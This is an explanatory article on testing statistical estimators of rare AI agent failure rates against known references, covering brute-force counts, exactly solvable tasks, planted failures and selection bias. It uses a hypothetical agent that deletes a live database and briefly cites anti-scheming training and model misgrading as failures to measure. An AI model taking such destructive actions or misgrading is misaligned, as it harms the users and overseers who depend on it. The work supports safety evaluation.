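# Testing estimates of rare agent failures against known failure rates

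## What is being estimated, and why does the estimator need testing?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands, calling other programs and deciding from the results what to do next. One complete run is called a trajectory. Some trajectories end in failure, as when an agent told to free up disk space deletes a live database, or an agent writing software leaves a security hole in it. Anyone releasing an agent needs to know how often such failures happen. For a good agent, the answer may be once in a hundred thousand runs or less, but even that can be too often. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, point out that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would occur thousands of times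 daily.

Ordinary test runs will almost never show a failure that rare. Researchers therefore use statistical methods that infer the rate from far fewer runs than counting failures would require. These estimates can be wrong by large factors, and checking their accuracy is a separate problem.

### The failure probability

The quantity being estimated is the failure probability p, the chance that a randomly drawn trajectory contains a failure. To define p, a tester has to fix the agent (its model, instructions, tools and settings), the distribution of tasks, the event that counts as a failure, and the judge (the program, model or person that decides whether a trajectory contains the failure). Changing any of these can change p.

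Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a very small example. They have a version of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, with extra training on secure code complete one line of a Python function that checks whether two secret tokens match. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time such a test takes can leak information about the secret. The judge is a parser, a program that reads the structure of the code. This example is much simpler than an agent with tools, but it includes every part of the definition. Vaguer failures need a judge with more discretion. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a trained model that grades answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as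 harmful. Any mistakes the judge makes directly affect p.

The failure probability p accounts for variation both in the tasks and in the agent's behavior, since the agent may act differently each time it gets the same task. If p(x) is the failure probability on a fixed task x, p is the average of p(x) over the distribution of tasks.

Two agents with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose one agent fails with probability 1 in 10,000 on every task, and another fails every time on 1 task in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both have p = 10⁻⁴. If each agent runs 10,000 times on each of 100 tasks, a million runs in all, the first produces about 100 failures. The second has a 99% chance of producing none, because the 100 tasks probably don't include one it fails.

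Published methods differ in which sort of chance they study:

- Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw random inputs for a model that always gives the same output to the same input.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the input fixed and study only the variation in what the model writes.
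- Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, average over both, using school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers.

Confusing the two also makes the error bars wrong. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites a case from code evaluation in which the usual interval, computed from all runs pooled, was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

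An agent's surroundings also vary. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists plugin errors, retries and timeouts as sources of variation alongside the model's own sampling. Fixing the model's settings therefore does not remove all the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds, from 60,000 agent trajectories, that the success rate from a single pass over the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next token (a word or a piece of one).

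### What counting costs

The obvious way to estimate p is naive Monte Carlo: run the unmodified system n times and report the fraction of runs that fail. The standard error of that fraction, its typical distance from the truth, is √(p(1−p)/n). What matters for a rare event is the error relative to p itself, and for small p this comes to

relative standard error ≈ 1/√(np).

The expected number of failures is np, so the estimate's precision depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. That takes 10⁷ runs at p = 10⁻⁵, as Kim and colleagues also find, and about 10¹¹ at p = 10⁻⁹, as Yang and colleagues calculate. An agent run can take minutes or hours and can be expensive, so even 10⁷ runs are usually impractical.

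Most tests of a rare failure that are small enough to be practical end with no failures. Such a result still gives an upper bound on the true failure probability p. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of −ln(0.05)/n, which is almost exactly 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. The 95% refers to repetitions of the test, so if p were above 3/n, fewer than one such test in twenty would end with no failures.

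In the secret-token example, 2,000 runs typically produce no failure, but Reichherzer and colleagues point out that "zero is not a rate". By the rule of three, those runs show only that p is probably below 0.0015. That is true of the model both before and after the security training, so the test cannot show whether the training helped. Settling that by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs. Reichherzer and colleagues also mention a study of anti-scheming training (training against covert misbehaviour) that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs, which by the same rule gives an upper limit of roughly 1 in 900. A stricter confidence level raises the upper limit. Kim and colleagues report one of 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ after zero failures in a million trials, because their two-sided 99% interval allows only a 0.5% chance that the upper limit falls below the true rate.

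### Splitting, importance sampling and extrapolation

Splitting breaks one rare event into several less rare ones. Suppose the agent that deletes the database has to pass three points on the way. It enters the directory where the database lives (1 run in 50). Having entered, it drafts a delete command that covers the database files (1 in 20). Having drafted it, it executes the command without checking (1 in 100). These numbers are invented, but the rule for combining them is general:

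p = 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵.

Each factor is a conditional probability, the chance that a run reaches the next point given that it has reached the previous one. Each is large enough to measure with a modest number of runs. The tester starts 1,000 runs, keeps those that reach the first point, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and lets every copy continue from that point. The tester also weights each copy so that copying adds no probability.

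| Stage | Runs started | Weight of each | Runs that reach the next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to directory | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 20 |
| Directory to draft command | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 |
| Draft command to execution | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |

The ten failures at the end have a total weight of 10 × 10⁻⁶, which is 10⁻⁵ again. Producing them took 3,000 partial runs. If the three stages behave like independent samples, the relative standard error is about 41%, and roughly 50,000 partial runs would reduce it to 10%. Counting failures directly would take ten million complete runs to reach the same error. Assuming independence is optimistic, because all 1,000 runs in the second stage descend from the same 20. If those 20 miss an important failure route (one of several distinct ways to reach the failure), their copies may miss it too.

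The method goes back to the 1950s, when physicists used it to study how particles pass through matter. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, explain that the variance is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal. A tester seldom knows in advance which levels will achieve this, so adaptive splitting chooses them during the run. It ranks the current trajectories by a progress score, which estimates how close each one is to failure, and places the next level so that a fixed share of them passes. With a share of three quarters, which Cérou and Guyader give as typical, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about forty levels.

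How well splitting works then depends on the progress score. The ideal score is the probability that the partial trajectory goes on to fail. But at the start of the run, as Yang and colleagues note, that probability is p itself, so anyone who could compute the ideal score would not need splitting. The scores used in practice are proxies for it. Liu and colleagues, for example, group unfinished texts by signals from inside the language model, and copy or drop texts within each group while keeping the group's total weight the same.

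In importance sampling, the tester instead samples from a modified system that fails more often, then corrects for the modification. If the modified system is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular failing trajectory, that trajectory counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is the sum of these corrected counts divided by the number of runs. Angell and colleagues modify the model by pushing its internal activations towards harmful answers, and Yang and colleagues modify it by changing its weights. Kim and colleagues leave the model unchanged and sample more heavily from the problems it tends to get wrong. The estimate is right on average provided the modified system can produce every failure that the original can, but it can be unreliable if the modified system produces some of those failures only very rarely.

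Extrapolation estimates a rare failure rate by measuring something more common and extending the trend. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the failure probability of each test query, puts these probabilities on a suitable logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line to the ten highest. It then extends the line to predict the failure probability of the worst query in a much larger deployment. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) fits a line across blends of the model with a less safe variant, where failures are frequent, and extends it back to the model itself. Both methods need the line to stay straight beyond the measured range.

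### Unbiased, accurate, well-calibrated

Papers on these methods often prove that an estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole study equals the true value. An unbiased estimator can still be far off in every single study. Naive Monte Carlo is unbiased, but if p = 10⁻⁵ and each study has 2,000 runs, 98% of studies will have no failures and give an estimate of 0. Nearly all the others will have one failure and give an estimate of 1/2,000, which is 50 times too high.

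An estimate is accurate if it is close to the truth. For rare events, we naturally measure the error as a factor, such as twice too high or ten times too low. Liu and colleagues prove that their form of splitting is unbiased however they group the partial texts, but the grouping affects how widely the estimates scatter. Sometimes a proof of unbiasedness covers only an idealised version of the method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply adaptive splitting to a model's internal activations and have to replace the true distribution of those activations with a fitted one. They acknowledge that any mismatch between the two can bias the result.

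The third property is interval coverage. A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a rule that should capture the true value in a stated fraction of repeated studies, often 95%. Coverage is the fraction in which it actually does, and the method is well-calibrated if the two fractions agree. In the example above, the textbook interval (estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) has a nominal coverage of 95% but an actual coverage of about 2%. When a sample contains no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes the same collapse for two other common intervals, the bootstrap and Student's t. The shortfall in coverage is smaller in milder conditions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds a coverage of 92.5% for nominal 95% intervals on 100 questions.

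The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, always had at least its nominal 95% coverage in the simulations of *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). However, it can be very wide. After 2,000 runs with no failures, it extends from 0 to about 0.0018, so its upper end is some 180 times the true rate when p = 10⁻⁵. It also applies only to plain counts, whereas splitting and importance sampling produce weighted sums. No such exact formula is generally available for these sums, and their intervals usually rely on approximations that need checking.

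These distinctions matter most for an assurance claim, which is a statement such as "this agent fails in fewer than one run in 100,000" that is offered to justify a decision. The claim depends on the upper bound for the failure rate. An estimator that is right on average but usually too low will support many false assurance claims.

### Testing where the truth is known

Testers need these estimators when failures are too rare to count in a practical number of runs. That rarity also leaves them without a reference value to check the estimate against, as Yang and colleagues note about their own work. Testers therefore have to check the estimators in other settings, where a reference value is available, and there are three main ways to do this.

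One way to get a reference failure rate is brute force. The researcher picks a system that takes little compute to run, runs it an enormous number of times, and counts the failures. The estimator is then tested on the same system with far fewer runs. Wu and Hilton ran small language models on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion) and allowed each estimator 2¹⁶ model calls (about 65,000). The reference rate is also an estimate, with its own sampling error.

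Another option is to build a task whose failure probability follows from its definition. A program that draws five random digits and fails if all five are sevens has p = 10⁻⁵ exactly. A probability known this way has no sampling error, however small the probability is, but the designer must also make the task hard in the ways that matter.

The last check is whether estimators that rest on different assumptions agree, and it is the only check available on the system of interest. Reichherzer and colleagues compute an extrapolated and a reweighted estimate from a single batch of runs. The extrapolation needs a straight trend, and the reweighting needs the batch to contain the right failures. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, but a small gap is harder to interpret because both use the same runs and could be wrong together.

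Even if an estimator does well in the first two kinds of test, one must still argue that the results carry over from the tested system to the one that matters. Work on extrapolation shows how this step can fail. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the same method to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that the answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven language models they tried. They attribute such errors to the assumptions that the trend stays straight and that the small sample already contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second assumption is especially problematic because no check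 of the sample can reveal a kind of prompt too rare to appear in it.

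## How is a reference failure rate obtained by brute force?

In a brute-force test, the reference estimate is the fraction of M runs of the unmodified system that fail, and the estimator under test is limited to n runs, where n is far smaller than M.

The chosen failure must be common enough for the large sample to produce many failures (Mp well above 1), but rare enough for the small budget to produce hardly any (np below 1). If np were larger, naive Monte Carlo would work, and the test would provide no information about rare events. A usable failure probability therefore lies between 1/M and 1/n. With only 10,000 reference runs, a tester cannot check an estimate of 10⁻⁶, so brute-force tests tend to cover more common failures than the estimators are meant for.

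### Next tokens in small transformers

For language models, this kind of test goes back to the benchmark by Wu and Hilton. They used three very small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models), with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each model takes a short string of random tokens and outputs the token it scores highest. A model "fails" when it outputs one particular token. That token is harmless and stands in for a rare event that a computer can check without a judge.

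The random strings come from eight distributions, each 21 to 34 tokens long:

- hexadecimal characters
- capitalised words from Python code, run together
- Python tokens ending with a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capitals and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish words
- a pattern prompt that pairs letters with words starting with those letters

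In every distribution, the program draws the random tokens independently of each other.

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton counted how often the model output each token over their 2³² random strings. The same sample gives counts for all 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary, so no token needs its own sample. Even so, the 24 combinations of model and distribution took about 10¹¹ model calls in total. From each combination, they picked 256 tokens at random among those with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the hexadecimal strings, the 2-layer model had only 159 such tokens and the 4-layer model had only 135, so the full benchmark has 5,926 targets.

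At p = 10⁻⁹, the target token has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of appearing even once in naive Monte Carlo with the estimators' budget of 2¹⁶ model calls. At 10⁻⁵ the chance is nearly one half, so the most common targets are only just rare enough to make naive sampling unreliable. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four distributions and finalised them before trying the other four, to avoid fitting the methods to the test. The results were similar on both halves. Their two importance samplers did better than their two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

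A reference rate also lets the tester distinguish bias from random error, because only random error shrinks as the number of samples grows. One of the extrapolation methods splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. When Wu and Hilton gave this method many more samples, its error fell at first, then levelled off above the importance samplers' error. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption.

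Parulekar and Liu later reused the benchmark's models, distributions and reference probabilities to test their form of adaptive splitting. They also worked out how noisy those probabilities are.

### Harmful answers

Angell and colleagues applied brute force to a more realistic failure. They took 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each of five openly available models, nearly 16 million in all. For each request, the reference is the share of answers that the judge counted as harmful. They then estimated the same probability by importance sampling, using 1,000 answers from a version of the model steered towards harmful output.

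For most requests the two figures were close, and the importance sampler got closer to the reference than naive Monte Carlo did with the same number of answers. In a smaller test on flattery and invented facts, with 20 leading questions for each, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size. Angell and colleagues conclude that their method matches brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

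The evidence is weak at 10⁻⁴ itself. A request with that failure probability produces one harmful answer in 10,000 on average, but it produces none 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The reference is then 0, 10⁻⁴, or at least 2 × 10⁻⁴, respectively, and none of these can confirm an estimate more precisely than to within a factor of several. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their references are less reliable for the rarest harms. Their method also produces much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, which 10,000 answers cannot test.

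The brute-force reference and the estimate use the same judge. If the judge wrongly counts some harmless answers as harmful, both include the mistake and can still agree. Comparing them therefore tests the sampling method but not the judge.

### Maths problems with stored answers

Kim and colleagues reduced the computation needed for a large reference sample by reusing stored answers. They wrote nine templates for school maths problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. Three models answered every version between 16 and 40 times, and the researchers stored the answers. A simulated run picks a version at random, draws K of its stored answers with replacement, and takes a majority vote. The run fails if the vote is wrong or tied. Simulated runs take almost no computation, so the reference could use a billion of them.

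Over ten rounds, the estimator in this test samples problems and makes the names and numbers from those the model got wrong more likely in the next round. This works because the failures cluster. In one template about juggling, 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Uniform sampling needed up to 156 times as many samples to reach the same confidence interval width, and in most cases more than twice as many.

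Kim and colleagues also tested the intervals by repeating each setting 100 times. They reported savings only where 98 to 100 of the 99% intervals contained the reference, so the published savings leave out settings whose intervals did badly. The filter is fairly loose, since a setting with a true coverage of 96% would pass nearly a quarter of the time.

The billion-run reference is very precise, but it measures the failure rate of the stored answers, which can differ from that of the live model. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to some problem 10% of the time. A majority vote over 16 fresh answers then fails about 6 times in 100,000. If the tester instead stores 16 answers and draws 16 from the store with replacement, the vote fails about 4 times in 1,000 on average, some 70 times as often, because a few stores contain four or more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues used this combination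 of 16 stored answers and 16-answer votes for one of their models. The test of the estimator is still fair, because the estimator and the reference draw on the same store, but the failure rates need more caution when applied to the live model.

The test also doesn't reach the "five nines" (99.999% reliability) in the paper's title, which would be a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The lowest failure rate with a usable reference was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 pairs of model and template, which had no failures in the store and may be the pairs closest to five nines.

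### How exact are the references?

A reference failure rate is a naive Monte Carlo estimate, so with k failures its relative standard error is about 1/√k. This is only a rough guide when k is small, because the errors are skewed, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is better. The 95% interval runs from the failure probability that gives a 2.5% chance of k or more failures to the probability that gives a 2.5% chance of k or fewer. The last column of the table shows this interval as a multiple of the reference, for a sample with the expected number of failures.

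| Reference runs | True failure probability | Expected failures | Relative standard error | 95% interval (multiple of the reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2³² | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% | 0.27 to 2.6 |
| 2³² | 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% | 0.72 to 1.35 |
| 2³² | 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| 2³² | 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 28% | 0.53 to 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 25 | 20% | 0.65 to 1.5 |
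| 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 10 | 32% | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 100% | 0.03 to 5.6 |

Four billion runs at a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ are less informative than 10,000 runs at 10⁻³, because they produce about four failures on average rather than ten. Many references in the Wu and Hilton benchmark have similarly small counts. According to Parulekar and Liu, 22% of the 5,926 targets have references with fewer than 20 occurrences, and 34% have fewer than 50.

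Suppose a paper reports that its estimate was within 1% of a reference with 13 failures. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because such a reference is typically off by 28%. If 13 is also the true expected number, a perfect estimator matches the reference to within 1% only when the sample contains exactly 13 failures, which has a probability of 11%. An estimator that is 31% too high matches it when the sample contains 17, which has a probability of 5.5%. The match is therefore only twice as likely for the perfect estimator as for the inaccurate one.

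The number of failures a reference needs depends on the size of the error the tester wants to detect. One reasonable rule is to keep the reference's relative standard error to at most a third of that error. Detecting an error of 50% then takes 36 failures, an error of 10% takes 900, and an error of 1% takes 90,000. At p = 10⁻⁵, 90,000 failures require about nine billion runs, roughly twice the size of Wu and Hilton's samples.

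Noisy references can still expose large errors. Parulekar and Liu found that the errors of two estimators had a standard deviation across tokens of 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the estimator and the setting. The noise in the references is at most about 0.19 orders of magnitude, too little to explain these errors. The noise matters more when two estimators perform similarly. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest occurrences, their splitting method lost its overall lead under one of their scores, most clearly on the 2-layer model.

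### Events selected by their own counts

A less obvious problem comes from using the same sample to choose the test events and to measure them. Angell and colleagues excluded from their comparison every request with no harmful answers in the reference sample. A request with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has a 90% chance of producing no harmful answers in 10,000, in which case it is excluded. Otherwise, its reference rate is at least 10⁻⁴, which is at least ten times too high. An importance sampler that correctly returned 10⁻⁵ would then appear to underestimate the rate by at least a factor of ten.

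This exclusion removed a large share of the requests for some models. Nearly all requests produced at least one harmful answer for Llama-3.2-1B, but only 18% did for Olmo-3-7B, so the comparison for Olmo-3-7B leaves out the requests where harm is probably rarest.

The size of the bias is easy to calculate. Let K be the number of failures in the reference sample, λ its expected value, and c the smallest count that the tester accepts. For rare events K follows a Poisson distribution very closely, and then

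average of K among accepted events = λ × P(K ≥ c−1) / P(K ≥ c).

The fraction on the right is always above 1, so among events with the same true probability, those selected have references that are too high on average. In the Wu and Hilton benchmark, the cut-off of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to 4.3 occurrences, so a token needs at least 5 to qualify. A token whose true probability is exactly 10⁻⁹ qualifies 43% of the time, and when it does, its reference is 45% too high on average. A token with half that probability qualifies 7% of the time, and its reference then averages 2.5 times the true probability. The bias is negligible for tokens far above the cut-off, because nearly all of them qualify.

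Dropping events with low counts reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparisons with minimum counts of 20 and 50, but these filters select on the same noisy counts at a higher threshold. A token with an expected count of 20 that passes the first filter has a reference that is 17% too high on average. For a token with an expected count of 50 that passes the second filter, the reference is 11% too high on average.

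The remedy is to choose the events using one sample, discard its counts, and estimate the reference rates from a fresh, independent sample. These estimates are unbiased for every chosen event, as long as the tester keeps events with a count of zero in the second sample. The score must therefore accept a reference of zero.

This makes the references less precise. If the tester splits an existing sample in half, the standard error of each reference grows by a factor of √2. Using only an eighth of the sample for selection increases it by just 7%, but more of the chosen events will lie outside the intended range. That is usually acceptable, because it changes which events the test covers without biasing their references. The tester can also select events on one half and score on the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

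The same care applies when the tester selects by the estimator's output. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 rewordings of each request and picked the one with the highest estimated probability of harm. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. They then sampled 200 new answers to each chosen rewording, which is the right way to check the estimate independently, but they again left out the cases with zeros.

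### Including the reference error in the comparison

Once the reference is free of selection bias, the tester can include its remaining error in the comparison. The quantity to study is the logarithm of the estimate divided by the reference. If the estimate has a relative standard error of s and the reference contains k failures, and the two samples are independent, then

standard error of ln(estimate / reference) ≈ √(s² + 1/k).

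For example, with s = 20% and k = 13, this comes to 0.34. Two correct results would then differ by less than a factor of about 1.95 in 95% of tests, so a 1.5-fold difference would not be evidence against the estimator.

Repeating the estimator many times and averaging makes s small but leaves 1/k unchanged. Even with a thousand repetitions, a tester whose reference has 13 failures cannot measure the estimator's bias to better than about 28%. With many test events, the tester can approximate the estimator's own mean squared error by averaging the squared log ratios and subtracting the average of 1/k.

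The formula is unreliable when k is very small and fails when k is zero. A more cautious method uses two 97.5% confidence intervals, a Clopper–Pearson interval for the reference and an interval for the estimator's average over repeated runs. The lower bound on the estimator's bias is the lower end of the estimator's interval divided by the upper end of the reference's. The upper bound is the upper end of the estimator's interval divided by the lower end of the reference's. Together, these bounds cover the bias with at least 95% confidence.

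The reference with 13 failures has an interval from 0.48 to 1.82 times its value. If the estimator within 1% of this reference averages 1% above it, and repeated runs determine that average to within 10%, the estimator's true bias can be anywhere from a factor of 0.5 to 2.3. A paper that reports the 1% gap should also report this range.

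## How can a test task with an exactly known failure rate be built?

A tester can avoid the sampling error of a brute-force reference by designing a task whose failure probability follows from its definition. The task can be a random process small enough for a computer to solve its equations, or a working agent with a failure planted at a chosen rate. A third option is to use a real language model and calculate an event's probability from the model's next-token probabilities. For all but the shortest outputs, this third option gives a very precise estimate rather than an exact value.

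### A ten-level walk

The simplest random process for this purpose is a Markov chain, which moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose an agent's condition is a level from 0 to 10. The agent starts at level 1, and at each step it rises one level with probability 0.2 or falls one level with probability 0.8. At level 0 it has recovered and the run ends, while at level 10 it has failed.

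Let h(i) be the probability that an agent at level i eventually fails. Then h(0) = 0 and h(10) = 1. From any level in between, the next step goes up or down, so

h(i) = 0.2 h(i+1) + 0.8 h(i−1).

This gives nine linear equations for nine unknowns, which a computer solves at once. In this case they can also be solved by hand. Rearranging gives

0.2 [h(i+1) − h(i)] = 0.8 [h(i) − h(i−1)],

so each gap between neighbouring levels is four times the gap below it. The lowest gap is h(1) itself, and the ten gaps add up to 1:

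h(1) × (1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹) = 1.

The sum in brackets is (4¹⁰ − 1)/3 = 349,525. The failure probability is therefore

p = h(1) = 3/(4¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 2.86 × 10⁻⁶.

By the same argument, the probability of reaching any level k is 3/(4ᵏ − 1). The tester therefore also knows every conditional probability that a splitting run estimates: 0.2 from level 1 to level 2, 0.238 from level 2 to level 3, and close to 0.25 after that. If a splitting program gives the wrong total, the tester can compare its estimates with these values to find the level where it went wrong. The walk in this form is an easy test because the level is a perfect progress score, so it mainly catches programming errors.

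A shortcut makes it much harder. Suppose that on the first step only, the agent jumps straight to failure with probability 10⁻⁵, and otherwise moves as before. Now

p = 10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 2.86 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.29 × 10⁻⁵.

About 78% of failures take the shortcut. Splitting can't copy these failures partway because they skip the intermediate levels of the progress score, and any copy made at level 2 or above has already passed the first step, where the shortcut occurs. A splitting run that starts with 1,000 trajectories has only a 1% chance of including one that takes the shortcut, so it will usually produce an estimate near 2.86 × 10⁻⁶, less than a quarter of the true value.

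The walk is also easy to check by brute force because an average run lasts fewer than two steps. A billion runs with the shortcut should produce about 12,860 failures, give or take 110. A count far outside that range means the simulator and the equations describe different tasks.

### Larger chains and exact solvers

For larger chains, programs called probabilistic model checkers do the same work. The user writes the rules of the chain, and the program lists every reachable state, sets up the equations and solves them. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) compares many such programs in a friendly competition.

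The tester has to check what "exact" means for a given solver. In the competition's category for stochastic games (models in which several players choose moves), "ε-exact" results are guaranteed to be within 10⁻⁶ of the true value. That would allow any answer from 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the walk without the shortcut, and an answer of zero for an event at 10⁻⁹. Storm, one of the programs, can calculate with fractions of whole numbers of any length, which avoids rounding error.

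The competition also tested rare-event simulators against known values. One model is a network of three queues, and the rare event is the second queue growing to six. The table shows the results from the longest runs, with the half-width of each confidence interval.

| Event | Exact value | FIG (splitting) | MODES (splitting) | DFTRES (importance sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue reaches 6 before it empties | 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | (9.3 ± 0.2) × 10⁻¹⁰ | (9.1 ± 0.8) × 10⁻¹⁰ | (9.2 ± 0.0002) × 10⁻¹⁰ |
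| Queue reaches 6 within 565 time units | 9.00 × 10⁻⁸ | (9.1 ± 2) × 10⁻⁸ | (9.1 ± 0.3) × 10⁻⁸ | (1.3 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁸ |

DFTRES was by far the most precise on the first event. On the second event, in the same network, its estimate was about one-seventh of the true value, and its interval excluded the true value at all four running times. Someone who had tested only the first event would have picked DFTRES as the best of the three programs. Without the exact value, the only sign of the error would have been that the programs' estimates differed.

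Some of the competition's reference values are only approximate, which makes disagreements hard to settle. In a model of chemical reactions in yeast, the reference is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. MODES gave 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ in its shortest run and 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ in its longest, with a half-width of only 0.05 × 10⁻⁶. Either the program or the reference could be wrong.

The shortcut problem also arose in the competition. Two of its models describe how component faults combine to make a computer system fail. FIG and MODES used naive Monte Carlo on these because the most likely failures take so few steps that the programs could not derive a useful progress score.

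A tester can compute a failure rate exactly only for small systems. Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards explain in *Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties* that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of interacting components. A standard example, in which philosophers around a table compete for shared forks, has more than 2¹⁴⁴ states with 150 philosophers, according to Jegourel in *Rare Event Simulation with Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking*. An agent built on a language model has far more possible states, because its state includes all the text it has read and written. The tester can still solve a small version of the system exactly and test the estimator on that version.

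Jegourel and colleagues also show how to derive a progress score from a logical description of the failure. If the failure requires several conditions, the score can count how many the run has met so far. For the agent that deletes a database, these conditions would be the three points it passes on the way. They warn that a score built this way may have too few levels, or that its levels may divide the probability unevenly, in which case the tester has to add rougher signals between them. A test task should therefore come with the score that a tester would plausibly have written without knowing the answer.

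### Failures planted in an agent

These chains contain no language model. To test an estimator on a working agent, the tester can put the random draw in the program that runs the agent. Suppose every run makes a certain tool call. At that call, the program writes a marker string to the log with probability 10⁻⁵, and a run counts as a failure if its log contains the string. Then p = 10⁻⁵ exactly, whatever the language model does, provided that the agent cannot write the string itself. Using a long random string that the agent never sees ensures this.

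The failure rate is no longer known exactly if the failure depends on how the agent responds. If the program instead returns a corrupted file with probability 10⁻⁵, and the failure is that the agent responds by deleting the original, then p is 10⁻⁵ times the unknown probability that the agent responds to a corrupted file by deleting the original.

Splitting needs intermediate stages between the start and the failure, and a single draw has none, so the tester may prefer several draws. If five tool calls each trigger independently with probability 0.1, and the task fails only if all five trigger, p is again 10⁻⁵. The number of triggers so far serves as the progress score. The failure is artificial, but unlike the walk, this task tests whether the splitting program correctly saves and copies an agent in the middle of a task, along with its files and open connections.

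Each copy of a run must draw new random numbers after the split. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which studies how language models react to rare failures, plants exactly one failure in each session of 50 trials, at a position fixed by a random seed. This makes the sessions reproducible, but in a test of splitting, all copies of a run would share its seed and fail at the same trial, so copying would provide no new information.

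To save model calls, the same experiment replaces about half of each session with synthetic history. The paper acknowledges that the model's context then contains much less of its own earlier output, and that the design cannot show whether this matters. Shortening runs this way keeps the planted probability but no longer tests the estimator on long runs.

Making the random draws outside the language model also limits which estimators the task can test. An importance sampler that changes the model's weights or activations doesn't affect those draws, so it cannot make the failure more common. To test such a sampler, the task must get its randomness from the model's own choice of tokens.

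### Events computed from next-token probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then draws one. If the event is a particular next token, the tester can read off its probability, however small. An exact calculation is still practical for an output of two tokens. GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the tester can run the model once after each possible first token and add up the results. With ten tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs, so the tester has to sample.

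Yang and colleagues found a way to make this sampling very efficient. Their basic event is that a target token v appears at least once among L generated tokens. If it does, there is exactly one position at which it appears for the first time, so

p = Σ P(v appears for the first time at position ℓ), summed over ℓ = 1, …, L.

Now consider position ℓ, given the tokens before it, y₁ to y_{ℓ−1}. If v is already among them, it cannot appear there for the first time. Otherwise, the chance that it does is the model's next-token probability, p(v | y₁ … y_{ℓ−1}). Averaging over the possible earlier tokens and adding up the positions gives the first-hit identity:

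p = E[ Σ p(v | y₁ … y_{ℓ−1}) × 1{v has not yet appeared} ].

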